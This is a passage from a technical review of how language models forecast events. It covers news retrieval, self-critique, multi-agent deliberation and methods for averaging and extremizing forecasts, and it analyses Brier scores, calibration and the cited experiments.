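In the third case, the news changed how the model interpreted the question, which was whether MATS applications would open in March. The model first took MATS to be an academic program that usually opens applications that month, and answered yes with 0.58. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, so the model switched to that meaning and answered no with 0.35. The right answer was yes. Advice to be cautious would not have helped much, because the search and the choice of snippets had failed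 before the model weighed any evidence.

These are single cases, and across all the questions the news did about as much good as harm. The table gives the share of correct yes-no answers, averaged over the four models:

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
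| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

With only 25 questions in each category, even the larger changes could be due to chance.

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores and ECE, but some of these can't be right. They asked for a yes or no and a confidence without specifying whether the confidence referred to the event or to the answer, much as in KalshiBench. The 0.85 in the tariff case was plainly confidence in a "no", while the 0.34 in the stock market case makes sense only as the probability of "yes". On geopolitics without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% of questions correctly. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, its Brier score would have been no worse than 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34, but they report 0.40. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how news affects calibration.

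### When the documents contain the answer

On open-ended questions, a good search can find articles that mention the right answer. Sarfati and colleagues checked whether the articles in each prompt did so. Depending on the dataset, Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles mentioned the answer and on 26% to 33% when they didn't. Search quality can't explain all of this difference, because an outcome that journalists already expect is both easier to forecast and more likely to be in the articles.

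The difference makes calibration hard. The model answered about 37% of the questions correctly, which implies that only about one in eight had the answer in its articles. A well-calibrated model would be very confident on those questions and about 30% confident on the rest. But an article that names the right courthouse may also name two others, and the prompt doesn't indicate whether the articles contain the answer.

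Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning shows which articles affect the forecast. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, making 1,303 removals. In 460 cases, the model's stated probability changed by more than five points. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs with all the articles. Overall, larger changes in probability were only weakly associated with larger changes in the reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.22).

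Some of the 107 cases are probably due to chance. Each probability was an average of three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about eight, so many changes of more than five points would occur even if nothing were removed. The researchers also measured similarity by comparing words and characters, which can miss a change in the argument. Even so, the result is a reason not to rely on the written reasoning to identify which article produced a forecast.

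### Searching once or several times

In a one-shot search, the model writes all its queries before it reads any results. In a repeated search, often called agentic search, it reads the first results and then decides what to look for next. Berman's *One Shot Is Not Enough* argues that repeated search gives a model several chances to find facts it did not know it was missing, but makes its behavior less predictable.

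*AIA Forecaster* compares both methods on ForecastBench with two unnamed search providers. In the one-shot version, the model wrote three queries and received the results. These are the Brier scores before any recalibration:

| Search | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.117 | 0.122 |
| Repeated | 0.114 | 0.118 |

Without search, the score was 0.123. Repeated search improved it by 0.003 with either provider, and switching from B to A improved it by 0.004. The weakest combination was barely better than no search, which may explain why some earlier studies found no benefit from searching. All these differences are small, and the comparison doesn't separate calibration from discrimination.

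The report on the AIA system offers a second explanation, which is that earlier studies gave models the market price, and a price already summarizes the news. On the ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, the scores were:

| | No search | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Without market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

These numbers support the explanation only weakly. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so including the price hardly reduced the benefit of searching. The comparison uses only 76 such questions, and any later information that got past the date filters would make search look better in both rows.

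A run of Murphy's system shows how a forecast can change during repeated search. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, which it did not. The model started at 50%. After one search it dropped to 5%, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. It then read about President Trump's executive order and Google's change to its maps, and jumped to 65%. It stayed at 65% through seven more steps, including one that showed that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images. It lowered the probability to 28% only when it submitted its forecast, reasoning that such sites take years to update.

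The last revision needed both retrieval and reasoning, because the model had already found the decisive fact but had not yet used it. Four other runs on the same question did not take that fact into account, and the average forecast across all five runs was 57%.

In this system the model keeps a written record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. To test whether the record helps, Murphy ran the same search without it. On market questions, keeping the record improved the Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.044 to 0.028 for Gemini 3 Flash. It did not help GPT-5.4, which scored 0.038 without the record and 0.041 with it. Repeated runs of the two Gemini models also agreed more closely when they kept the record, but that alone doesn't show better calibration, since all the runs may share an error.

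### Which search provider to use

Metaculus tested search on live questions in its spring 2026 tournament. Eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements, including one that did no research. The bot with Perplexity's Sonar Pro had the highest average peer score, 3.47 (95% confidence interval −2.04 to 8.99), just ahead of the one with AskNews at 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). The AskNews bot scored higher than the bot without research, but their intervals overlapped. The AskNews bot was clearly ahead of only three others, two that used search from the company Exa and one that used Gemini 2.5 Pro's built-in search.

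Surprisingly, a model from early 2025 forecast events in 2026 without any news and did not fall clearly behind. Each question's background and fine print give it some current information, and the prompt's advice to favor the status quo suits a tournament where most yes-no questions resolve no. The test was also too imprecise to rule out a useful benefit from AskNews, whose interval extends 3.5 points on either side of the estimate.

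Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports no consistent winner in earlier seasons either, as the best provider changed from season to season in three rounds of tests in 2025. It recommends combining two or three sources, because bots that used more sources tended to have higher tournament scores in a survey of 39 bot makers (r = 0.42). Prizewinners used 1.75 sources on average, and the others used 1.00. But winners also made about four times as many model calls per question, so the extra sources may only be a sign of more elaborate bots. In the following survey, *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* (2026), no feature of the bots had a statistically significant link to their scores after correction for the 33 tests.

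## Reviewing and revising a forecast

Many systems have a model review the forecast after the search and reasoning are finished. In the S-1 example, the reviewer added the fact that companies can submit a confidential draft first, and lowered the forecast from 12% to 8%. How much a review can add depends on whether it brings in information or considerations that the first forecast missed.

A model that criticizes its own draft has the same training and documents as before, plus the argument it has already written. Copies of one model that read each other's forecasts also share their training, but each may have reasoned differently. Models from different companies were trained on different data, so one may have learned a filing rule that another did not. If the models have also read different documents, one can supply a fact that the others lack.

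### Human precedents

In the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey described in 1969, experts write down their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports that research on such exchanges has produced mixed results. It cites several experiments in which the average of small groups' consensus estimates was more accurate than the average estimate of a large crowd whose members did not talk.

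A person can also review an estimate alone. *Probing LLM World Models* (2025), which has language models guess quantities, cites the psychology experiment *Measuring the Crowd Within*. Participants guessed a quantity and later had to guess again. On average, the second guess was worse than the first, but the mean of the two was better than either. A review that replaces the draft loses the benefit of averaging.

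### Why revisions should be unpredictable

As with a search, well-calibrated forecasts should have the same average before and after a review. A coherent forecaster meets a stricter rule, because its current forecast already takes account of everything it expects to conclude later. If it expected reviews to lower its forecasts of 12% to 8% on average, it would say 8% at once. With p as the draft and q as the revised forecast:

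average of q, over all questions with draft p = p

Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. If a draft and its revision lack this property, either the drafts or the revisions are wrong on average for questions with the same draft forecast, and a simple formula could improve them. A calibration test can miss this kind of error in the revisions. Suppose a reviewer changes forecaster B's recalibrated forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1 to forecaster A's constant 0.4. Both sets are perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer has removed all of B's discrimination.

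Researchers can look for predictable revisions without waiting for any outcomes. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) derives a test for a series of forecasts of the same event that uses only the revisions. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied a simpler version to six models and questions from Metaculus and Polymarket. They fitted a line to the revisions:

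q − p = M × p + constant + error

For a coherent forecaster, M differs from zero only by chance. A positive M means that high forecasts tend to rise relative to low ones, so the model moves further in the direction of its first view. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment.

When the models reasoned in a chain of thought, M was positive in all 18 combinations of model and system prompt, and significantly so in 15. It averaged 0.037 per reasoning step, enough to widen the gap between forecasts of 80% and 20% by about two points. When two copies of a model debated opposite sides, M was negative in 12 of the 18 combinations and never significantly different from zero, though the estimates were also noisier.

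One system prompt encouraged the models to challenge their first beliefs. It lowered average M in chains of thought from 0.031 to 0.018, but nearly all of that fall came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and M rose for three of the six models.

GPT-4o estimated the model's probability at each step from the text, as the model did not state one. An argument may sound undecided at the start only because it has not yet reached its conclusion, which would make M positive without any bias. However, combinations with M further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which suggests that M measures a real fault.

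A model can also become more confident as it gathers evidence without forecasting any better. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked two versions of a forecasting agent as they researched 229 ForecastBench questions. One version's average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score went from 0.176 to 0.183. The other's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160.

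### A model criticizing its own draft

Few experiments have tested self-criticism on forecasts. The most direct evidence comes from Schoenegger and colleagues, who compared 38 prompts, several of which involve some kind of review. The self-critique prompt instructs the model to explain its reasoning, look for errors or omissions, and give a corrected answer. The premortem prompt is the closest to the advice to "consider the opposite". It instructs the model to imagine that a year has passed and explain why the event happened, then why it did not.

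The last column repeats the earlier estimate of k, the multiplier on each forecast's distance from 50% that gives the best score. A k below 1 indicates overconfidence.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13.4 | – | 0.9 |
| Chain of thought | 17.2 | −0.016 | 0.9 |
| Self-critique | 16.5 | −0.009 | 0.9 |
| Premortem | 15.4 | −0.013 | 1.0 |
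| Reflect on what was overlooked | 14.9 | −0.010 | 1.0 |
| Simulated debate | 13.9 | −0.008 | 1.1 |
| Three answers, keep the most consistent | 16.3 | +0.005 | 0.8 |

None of these changes in the Brier score was significant after correction for the number of prompts. Self-critique is best compared with the chain of thought, since both have the model reason first. The added review brought no visible gain. The premortem and the simulated debate kept forecasts closer to 50% than the chain of thought did, but the values of k are too imprecise to show better calibration. The model wrote its draft and review in a single response and gave only a final number, so the experiment can't show which way the review moved the forecast.

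Results on factual questions are mixed too. *When Hindsight is Not 20/20* (2024) found that self-reflection improved ChatGPT's performance on one set of questions and worsened it on another. Reflection hurt more often when the model's initial answers were reliably correct, and helped on harder questions. The paper also cites an earlier finding that some of the reported gains may depend on outside feedback, such as a rule that stops the revisions once the answer is right. Forecasters can't get that feedback before the event.

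The way a system presents the draft may also matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' confidence after receiving advice on an answer with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. When a model saw its own earlier answer and the advice was neutral, it was overconfident by 0.14 on a scale where zero is ideal. When the advice contradicted its answer, it was underconfident by 0.25 if it could see that answer and by 0.31 if it could not.

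If this also holds for forecasts, a model that rereads its own draft will tend to stick to it, while a model that receives criticism will revise its forecast too readily. Adding a critic could then replace overconfidence with underconfidence.

### Models reading each other's forecasts

*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) compared groups of three copies of one model with groups of three different models. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the questions were 202 resolved yes-no questions from the Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. In the first round, each model forecast alone, using a version of the Metaculus prompt. In the second, it read the other two forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and could revise its own but was told not to feel obliged to. In both rounds, the group's forecast was the median of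 the three individual forecasts.

The background information came from forecasters' comments on Metaculus, which Gemini condensed into three pieces per question. Every model in the group saw all three pieces when information was shared, and each saw one when it was distributed. The table gives the log loss, which is the log score with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | Change | p |
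|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies of one model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

A fall of 0.020 in log loss means about 2% more probability on what happened, such as 61% instead of 60%. Only one of the four changes was significant, and Schneider and Schramm did not correct for running four tests. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by four, which turns 0.017 into 0.068. Among groups made up of copies of one model, almost all the harm came from the Gemini groups, whose log loss rose by 0.047 and 0.052. The GPT-5 and Sonnet groups hardly changed.

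Part of the gain for groups of different models may have come from averaging rather than from the arguments. If every model moves some way towards the other two, the group's median moves towards its mean. Comparing the group's revised median with the mean of its first-round forecasts would show whether the discussion added anything.

Schneider and Schramm judged calibration by eye. The curves from before and after the exchange overlapped or crossed without a consistent pattern. With 202 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.07, so they could have missed a moderate change in either direction. They cite two studies in which discussion improved human experts' calibration even when everyone had the same background material, but their results don't show whether it does the same for models.

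Other tests give little reason to expect that discussion among copies improves calibration. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's Polymarket experiment, copies that debated scored worse than copies whose forecasts the program averaged, though both had the same reliability. In *Refine and Align* (2025), where agents debated questions about images, additional rounds raised the ECE from 0.146 to 0.188.

The experiment was also meant to test whether models can pool information, but the distributed groups had little useful information to share. Before any exchange, models that saw all three pieces of information did not forecast significantly better than models that saw none.

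### Giving each model different evidence

In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) built InfoDelphi, a system based on such pooling. To test it, they assembled PolyGym, a set of 375 yes-no questions from Polymarket that resolved in September 2025 or later. Each question comes with up to 30 stored documents, cut to 500 characters each, and all methods that use evidence draw on these same documents.

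InfoDelphi first ranks a question's documents by how well their words match the question. All three agents, which are copies of one model, receive the better-matching half. The program hands out the rest one at a time, in turn, so each agent also has documents that the others can't see. The agents then forecast and give their reasons. In the second round, each agent reads the others' probabilities and excerpts from their reasons, then forecasts again.

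The program combines the agents' forecasts by averaging their log odds, giving more weight to forecasts further from 50%. For example, forecasts of 90%, 60% and 60% combine to give about 85%, whereas a plain average would be 70%.

These are the results with GPT-5.4-mini as the model throughout:

| Method | Procedure | Brier score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | One answer, no documents | 0.201 | 66.7% |
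| Sequential Bayesian | Five agents update one forecast in turn | 0.256 | 62.1% |
| Chain of thought | One reasoned answer | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Self-consistency | Mean of five reasoned answers | 0.221 | 69.6% |
| Halawi and colleagues' prompt | Three structured answers, combined | 0.238 | 65.3% |
| Superforecaster prompt | One structured answer | 0.242 | 68.8% |
| Debate | Three agents, all documents, two rounds | 0.202 | 73.9% |
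| Mixture of agents | Three answers, a fourth agent combines them | 0.220 | 70.9% |
| Crowd ensemble | Median of five answers | 0.245 | 65.9% |
| AIA Forecaster's method | Ten answers and a supervisor | 0.247 | 67.7% |
| InfoDelphi, first round only | Split documents, no exchange | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| InfoDelphi | Split documents, two rounds | 0.178 | 77.9% |

InfoDelphi has by far the best score, but the table also shows how noisy single runs are. Self-consistency scored 0.005 worse than one chain of thought with the same prompt, even though the mean of several forecasts can't have a worse Brier score than the average of their individual scores.

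Li and colleagues then changed one part of InfoDelphi at a time:

| Version | Brier score | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Documents dealt out at random | 0.188 | 76.2% |
| Only 30% of documents shared | 0.191 | 75.5% |
| All documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Equal weights | 0.196 | 74.9% |
| Third round added | 0.196 | 75.7% |
| No second round | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Probabilities exchanged without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |

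They conclude that deliberation works because of the split, but the evidence is thin. In a separate test with three runs per model, InfoDelphi averaged 0.189 with what must be GPT-5.4-mini, with a standard deviation of 0.009. The run that scored 0.178 was therefore lucky, and the version without the split, at 0.193, is only 0.004 worse than InfoDelphi's average.

The evidence that the exchange itself helps is stronger. Over three runs, the second round improved GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 0.208 to 0.189, DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.184 to 0.163 and Llama 4 Scout's from 0.209 to 0.204.

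In one example, the exchange improved a forecast of whether buyers would commit more than $1.8 billion to a sale by the cryptocurrency project MegaETH. The correct answer was no. One agent had read about massive demand and gave a probability of 86%, while the other two had found a total of $1.39 billion and gave 12% and 3%. After reading their reasons, the first agent lowered its forecast to 11%, and the combined forecast was 6%. A single agent with all the documents had forecast 95%, apparently because it gave more weight to the excitement in most of them than to the total.

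But one of the agents had also read a Polymarket page that showed the question had resolved no. Li and colleagues required only that documents predate the resolution date, so the documents can report the event itself. On a question about whether Gemini 3.0 would come out on November 28, the agents had articles about its November 18 launch. In such cases, the exchange corrects mistakes in reading, which is useful but provides little evidence about how models should revise a forecast of something still unknown.

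### Whether numbers alone can carry evidence

Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why agents have to exchange reasons. They appeal to the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a second forecast q depends on nothing but the first forecast p, then it can't contain more information about the outcome Y:

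I(Y; q) ≤ I(Y; p)

From this they conclude that agents who exchange only probabilities can never gain information about the outcome. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't apply to this exchange, because an agent's second forecast depends on both its own documents and the other agents' probabilities, which reflect documents it hasn't read.

Suppose the public evidence justifies a 10% chance of the S-1 filing, or odds of 1 to 9. Two agents each hold a separate piece of private evidence that raises their own forecast to 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. If the two pieces are independent, given the outcome, the agents can multiply their odds and divide by the public odds, so as not to count the public evidence twice:

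(1/3 × 1/3) / (1/9) = 1

Odds of 1 mean 50%, a forecast that neither agent could have made alone, and they reached it by exchanging numbers.

Chu and Shen (2026) tested this formula in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*. In one task, three agents each read a different sensor, which was right 70% of the time, and reported the probability that a machine was in a certain state. With two Qwen models, the formula recovered the exact answer for all 32 combinations of readings.

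In a second task, one agent knew what a customer had ordered and the other knew the product's specifications. If there are two equally likely connector types, each agent can only put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen, so their probabilities don't show whether the order and product match. Combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

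Agents that share their reasons can also see whether their evidence overlaps. If both agents in the S-1 example had raised their forecasts because of the same report about banks, the right answer would still be 25%. Their probabilities would be the same as if they had used different evidence, so only their explanations would show the overlap. This may be why InfoDelphi did no better when agents shared only probabilities than when they shared nothing.

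The theorem does set a limit for copies that have read the same documents, because discussion can't add information that isn't in those documents or the model's training. A first draft can leave much of that information unused. In the WorldAtlas forecast, the model read that the site uses fixed map images but didn't use this fact until several steps later. A review that brings out such a fact improves the forecast without new information. This is consistent with the martingale rule as long as nobody could have predicted from the draft which way the forecast would move.

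### Confidence after an exchange

Li and colleagues describe the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also measures discrimination, and they report neither expected calibration error nor a calibration curve. Their results still suggest overconfidence. GPT-5.4-mini was right more often when it read the documents than when it answered without them (69.9% against 66.7%), but its Brier score was worse. The agents' forecasts were on average about 36 percentage points from 50%, or 86% confidence in the answer they favored, while even the complete system was right only 77.9% of the time.

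A rough estimate is possible for the combined forecasts as well. Li and colleagues sorted forecasts by their distance from 50% and gave the accuracy and Brier score of the lowest and highest quarters. If these are the forecasts behind the score of 0.178, the figures for the middle half follow by subtraction. With a as the share of right answers in a group and c as the typical confidence in them:

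Brier score ≈ a × (1 − a) + (c − a)²

| Forecasts by distance from 50% | Right | Brier score | Estimated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest quarter | 63% | 0.235 | 66% |
| Middle half | 77% | 0.21 | 96% |
| Furthest quarter | 95% | 0.052 | 99% |

By this estimate, the system was overconfident by about 11 points overall, and almost all of that came from the middle half. The weighting may be partly responsible, since it favors the most extreme agent. The first round has no matching breakdown, so it is unclear whether the exchange increased or reduced overconfidence.

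Agreement among the agents is weak evidence that they are right. When all three had the same documents, the second round removed about 90% of the variance between their forecasts. It removed about as much when the program assigned the documents at random, and 73% in the standard version. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate multiple-choice questions. Of the questions on which the models disagreed at first, 23.9% ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer.

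InfoDelphi's worst case was a question about whether Israel would strike Iran by November 30. All three agents had read about the Israeli strikes of June 13 and forecast 98%. In the second round, they read each other's accounts of the same strikes and raised their forecasts to between 99.5% and 99.8%, for a combined forecast of 99.6%. The question resolved no, probably because its rules did not count the June strikes. The second round worsened the Brier score only from 0.96 to 0.99, but it worsened the log score from −3.9 to −5.5.

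## Averaging several forecasts

In a debate, models change one another's forecasts before anyone combines them. An ensemble can skip the discussion and leave everything to a formula.

### Three formulas

The mean adds up the forecasts and divides by their number, and the median takes the middle one. The third common method averages the log odds and turns the result back into a probability. With p₁ to pₙ as the separate forecasts and q as the combined one:

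ln(q / (1 − q)) = (1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

The five S-1 runs show how the methods differ. In the second row, the first run gives 0.1% instead of 5%.

| Five runs | Mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 20% | 10.2% | 8% | 9.1% |
| 0.1%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 20% | 9.2% | 8% | 4.3% |

When one run's forecast drops from 5% to 0.1%, the median stays the same and the mean falls by one point. The log-odds average falls by more than half, because that run's odds are divided by about 50. This larger drop is right if the run has found decisive evidence, but dangerous if it has misread the question.

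### Random scatter and shared error

For the mean m, the gain from averaging follows exactly from the separate forecasts, whatever the outcome o turns out to be:

(m − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − m)²

The last term is the variance of the forecasts. For the original five S-1 runs it is 0.003, so the mean forecast's Brier score will be 0.003 better than the runs' average score, whether or not OpenAI files. The mean forecast can still score worse than the best run.

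Averaging can also improve calibration. Suppose the right probability is 50% on every question, but each run forecasts 30% or 70% at random. Only half of the events forecast at 70% then happen, so a single run is overconfident. The mean of many runs is close to 50%, which is well calibrated.

Errors that the forecasts share remain. If every model's probabilities are on average 12 points too high, so are their means. More generally, suppose each forecast's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the mean then has variance:

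v × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Averaging five forecasts removes 64% of the variance if the correlation between them is 0.2, but only 16% if it is 0.8. At 0.8, averaging even a thousand forecasts would remove only 20%.

### Two signals

Even if every forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the average of their forecasts may not be. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each see a signal that is right 80% of the time. If both signals indicate that the event will happen, both forecasters say 80%, and the mean, median and log-odds average are also 80%.

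If the signals are independent given the outcome, each one multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Together they raise the odds from 1 to 16, a probability of 16/17, or 94%. The average, 80%, is underconfident by 14 points because it doesn't count the second signal as additional evidence. If both forecasters had read the same signal, 80% would be right.

The table covers both cases and a pair of overconfident forecasters who predict 90% when their signal is yes and 10% when it is no. The scores include the questions on which the signals disagree or are both no.

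| Each forecaster says | Signals | Average when both say yes | Event then happens | ECE of the average | Brier score of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 80% | 94% | 0.10 | 0.131 |
| 80% | Same | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.160 |
| 90% | Independent | 90% | 94% | 0.03 | 0.119 |
| 90% | Same | 90% | 80% | 0.10 | 0.170 |

A single forecaster who says 80% has an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.160. Averaging two such forecasters with independent signals therefore improves accuracy but worsens calibration. In the third row, averaging turns overconfidence into underconfidence. Each forecaster is ten points too high when its signal points to yes, but when both signals do, their average is four points too low. In the last row the overconfidence remains, because the second forecaster adds no new information.

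### Extremizing

The remedy for an underconfident average is to push it towards 0 or 1, which forecasters call extremizing. The usual formula multiplies the log odds of the average p by a number a:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p))

The right values of a for the table's four rows are 2, 1, 1.26 and 0.63. A value below 1 pulls the average back towards 50%. Extremizing therefore improves the average when the forecasters have different evidence, but makes it worse when they share the same evidence or are already sufficiently overconfident.

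Choosing the wrong a makes the score worse. If two forecasters are each 80% sure of their answer, setting a = 2 improves the Brier score of their average by 0.014 when their signals are independent, but worsens it by 0.020 when they read the same signal. The log score improves by 0.055 in the first case and worsens by 0.115 in the second. If half of the questions are of each kind and nobody knows which are which, the event happens 86% of the time when both forecasters say yes, and the best a is about 1.3.

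Peng and colleagues, who combine model forecasts, trace the method to research on human forecasters. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014), Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave as one reason that forecasters have partly independent information. The other reason is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. A forecaster who should say 98% can err upwards by only two points but downwards by many more, so noisy forecasts near either end average out too close to the middle. Satopää, Baron and colleagues published the formula's single-number adjustment the same year in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar later linked the right amount of extremizing to how much the forecasters' information differs.

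Pushing away from 50% can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. The two agents who each raised a public 10% for the S-1 filing to 25% on separate evidence should end up at 50%, but the formula with a = 2 gives 10%. It has to push away from the shared starting point b instead:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = ln(b / (1 − b)) + a × [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(b / (1 − b))]

With b = 10%, p = 25% and a = 2, this gives 50%.

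The sensor task of Chu and Shen shows how much shared evidence matters. Each of the three agents sees its own sensor and the same inspection of the machine. Adding up the agents' log odds is the same as extremizing their average with a = 3. The table gives the log loss, which is 0.693 for always answering 50%. Chu and Shen report only the average log loss for the mean, 0.514, but the task's description is enough to calculate both parts.

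| Formula | Inspection uninformative | Inspection right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.563 | 0.465 |
| Sum of log odds | 0.482 | 0.638 |
| Sum of log odds, counting the inspection once | 0.482 | 0.398 |

The sum is exactly right when the inspection is uninformative, because the agents then share no evidence. When the inspection is informative, the sum counts it three times and performs much worse than a plain mean, close to chance.

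### Twelve models and 925 people

In late 2023, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues ran the best-known early test of a model ensemble, published as *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024). They put 31 yes-no questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and much smaller ones such as Mistral 7B. They asked each model every question three times within two days of the question opening, then took the median of all the answers to that question.

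The ensemble's Brier score was 0.20, and the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human participants scored 0.19. The difference was not significant, but with 31 questions the test could rule out only differences larger than about 0.08. The 12 models' individual scores averaged 0.23, so taking their median improved on a typical model. GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, better than the ensemble, though that difference could also be due to luck.

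The models tended to overestimate the chance of yes. Their forecasts averaged 57%, while 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved yes. If the ensemble's median forecasts were also 12 points too high on average, subtracting 12 points from each would have improved its Brier score by about 0.015, more than the gap between its score and the human crowd's. When the researchers call the ensemble overconfident, they mean that it predicted too many events.

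Reliability, the calibration term in Murphy's split of the Brier score, was 0.041 for the ensemble and between 0.055 and 0.212 for 11 of the 12 models. The exception was Falcon 180B, with 0.027. Chance alone would produce much of the apparent improvement in calibration from averaging. If the 31 medians filled five groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a reliability of about 0.03, and single models whose forecasts spread over more groups would have a higher one.

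A second experiment compared averaging with revising. Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median and let them change their forecasts.

| Model | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Mean of first forecast and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models' forecasts improved, but a plain mean did significantly better than either model's own adjustments. These models are now several generations old.

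### Combining weaker models

Peng and colleagues ran the largest study so far of whether two weaker models can match a stronger one. They used the forecasts of 70 models on ForecastBench from July 2024 to June 2026, and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups so that all the models in a group had answered the same set of at least 1,000 questions. In each group, they set aside the model with the best Brier score and tested every pair of the remaining models, 1,121 pairs in total.

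Besides the plain averages, they tested two formulas with fitted weights:

q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, with a maximum of 1

ln(q / (1 − q)) = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

For each pair, they chose the weights that gave the best Brier score on half the questions, then scored the pair on the other half. The weights could not be negative but did not have to add up to 1. The table gives the share of pairs that did at least as well as both their members, and at least as well as the strongest model.

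| Formula | Brier score, against both members | ECE, against both members | Brier score, against strongest | ECE, against strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted mean | 96% | 63% | 28% | 69% |
| Fitted log odds | 91% | 51% | 7% | 26% |
| Plain mean | 66% | 42% | 6% | 24% |
| Plain log-odds average | 61% | 42% | 5% | 28% |

Plain averaging improved accuracy more reliably than it improved calibration. The mean had a better Brier score than both models in two thirds of the pairs, but a better ECE than both in fewer than half. The two-signal example would lead us to expect this gap, but it can also arise when a well-calibrated model is averaged with a badly calibrated one and the mean's calibration falls between theirs.

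The fitted mean did best on every measure, and its weights suggest why. These are the results for four of the groups in a second test, which required at least 4,000 shared questions:

| Strongest model | Brier score | Best weaker pair | Weights | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.153 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B | 0.38, 0.41 | 0.137 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.177 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large | 0.52, 0.14 | 0.148 |
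| Magistral Medium | 0.159 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 0.37, 0.36 | 0.138 |
| o4-mini | 0.144 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 0.44, 0.25 | 0.146 |

In the second row, the weights add up to 0.66, so the formula averages the forecasts and also lowers them by about a third, which corrects a lean towards yes. If both models forecast 60%, the formula gives 40%. The log-odds formula can't correct this lean because it leaves a forecast of 50% unchanged, and its best pair for the same group scored only 0.170.

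On one group of financial questions, the best pair gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a weight of 0.54 and its partner a weight of 0.0000. The pair scored 0.201 and the strongest model 0.247, so the whole gain came from multiplying Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts by 0.54, without any averaging.

Lowering the forecasts seems to matter less for newer models. In the seven main groups that include Claude Haiku 4.5, from late 2025, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.99 and 1.06. In the other nine groups, they add up to between 0.66 and 0.80. These nine include the five groups in which pairing helped most. Either newer models lean less towards yes, or the mix of questions changed.

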